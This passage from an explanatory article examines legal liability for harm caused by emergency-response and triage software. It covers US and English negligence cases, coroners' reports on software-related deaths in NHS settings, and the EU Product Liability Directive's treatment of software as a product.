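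*Turner v. United States* (2013) concerned a couple who fell from their boat in North Carolina. Someone reported them overdue, but the Coast Guard did not launch a search that night. The wife survived and the husband died. The court ruled for the government because the Coast Guard had no duty to search and had not made the couple's position worse.

This standard would rarely cover a badly chosen objective. If a planner sends the helicopter north and the swimmer dies in the south, the swimmer is no worse off than if nobody had searched. The same is usually true of suspending a search. A family would have a stronger case if other boats had gone home because they believed the Coast Guard was still searching.

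The government also has immunity for decisions that involve policy judgment. In *Thames Shipyard v. United States* (2003), an appeals court applied this immunity to the Coast Guard's decisions during the rescue of a fishing boat's crew. But the Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) that the immunity does not cover an official who breaks a specific, mandatory rule. The Coast Guard's old presumption of distress was arguably such a rule. Its replacement calls for judgment, so mistakes may now be harder to challenge in court.

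English courts make a similar distinction for ambulances. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable after its crew took about 40 minutes, without good reason, to reach a woman with severe asthma. The judges noted that the case did not involve a shortage of ambulances or competing priorities. An optimizing program is designed to choose between competing priorities, so a patient who fared worse because of its objective would have a weaker claim than one whose crew simply took too long.

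### Coroners and software suppliers

Coroners in England and Wales can ask what went wrong with the software as well as with the staff. If an inquest reveals a risk of future deaths, the coroner must report it to someone who could act, and that person normally has 56 days to reply. The coroner cannot award damages or force the recipient to change anything.

Emily Harkleroad, 31, died of a blood clot in the lungs in December 2022 after delays in treatment at a hospital in Durham. The emergency department had recently changed its computer system. In a 2024 report, the assistant coroner, Rebecca Sutton, was concerned that the new system did not let doctors and nurses see at a glance which patients were most urgent. The software left staff to work out the order for themselves on a crowded shift, so better training alone would not have fixed the problem.

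An earlier case concerned the scripted questions that call-takers ask. William Mead, a one-year-old, died of sepsis in December 2014 after his mother had called the NHS advice line. The call-taker had no medical training and followed a software script. NHS England's investigation, published in January 2016, found a series of missed opportunities by doctors and the advice line. It also found that the software was not sensitive enough to the signs of sepsis, and that a doctor taking the call would probably have recognized the danger. Blaming the call-taker would have left the script unchanged for later callers.

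Families who want compensation from a software supplier may first have to show that the software is legally a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a risk score that New Jersey courts use when deciding whether to release people before trial. A man released under that system had been accused of killing her son days after his release. An appeals court rejected the claim, partly because it considered the score information and guidance rather than a product under state law. A court might treat a triage score the same way. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed, so American courts might not exclude all software.

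The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A person injured by defective software will not have to prove that the supplier was careless. If the supplier refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the supplier proves otherwise.

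The injured person still has to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. This is easier to show for London's memory fault than for a wrong objective. If an ambulance service orders a program that always sends the nearest vehicle, the supplier can reply that it delivered what was ordered, and the service will have to defend the choice. The supplier has a much weaker defense if it chose the objective itself and never told the service what the program maximized.
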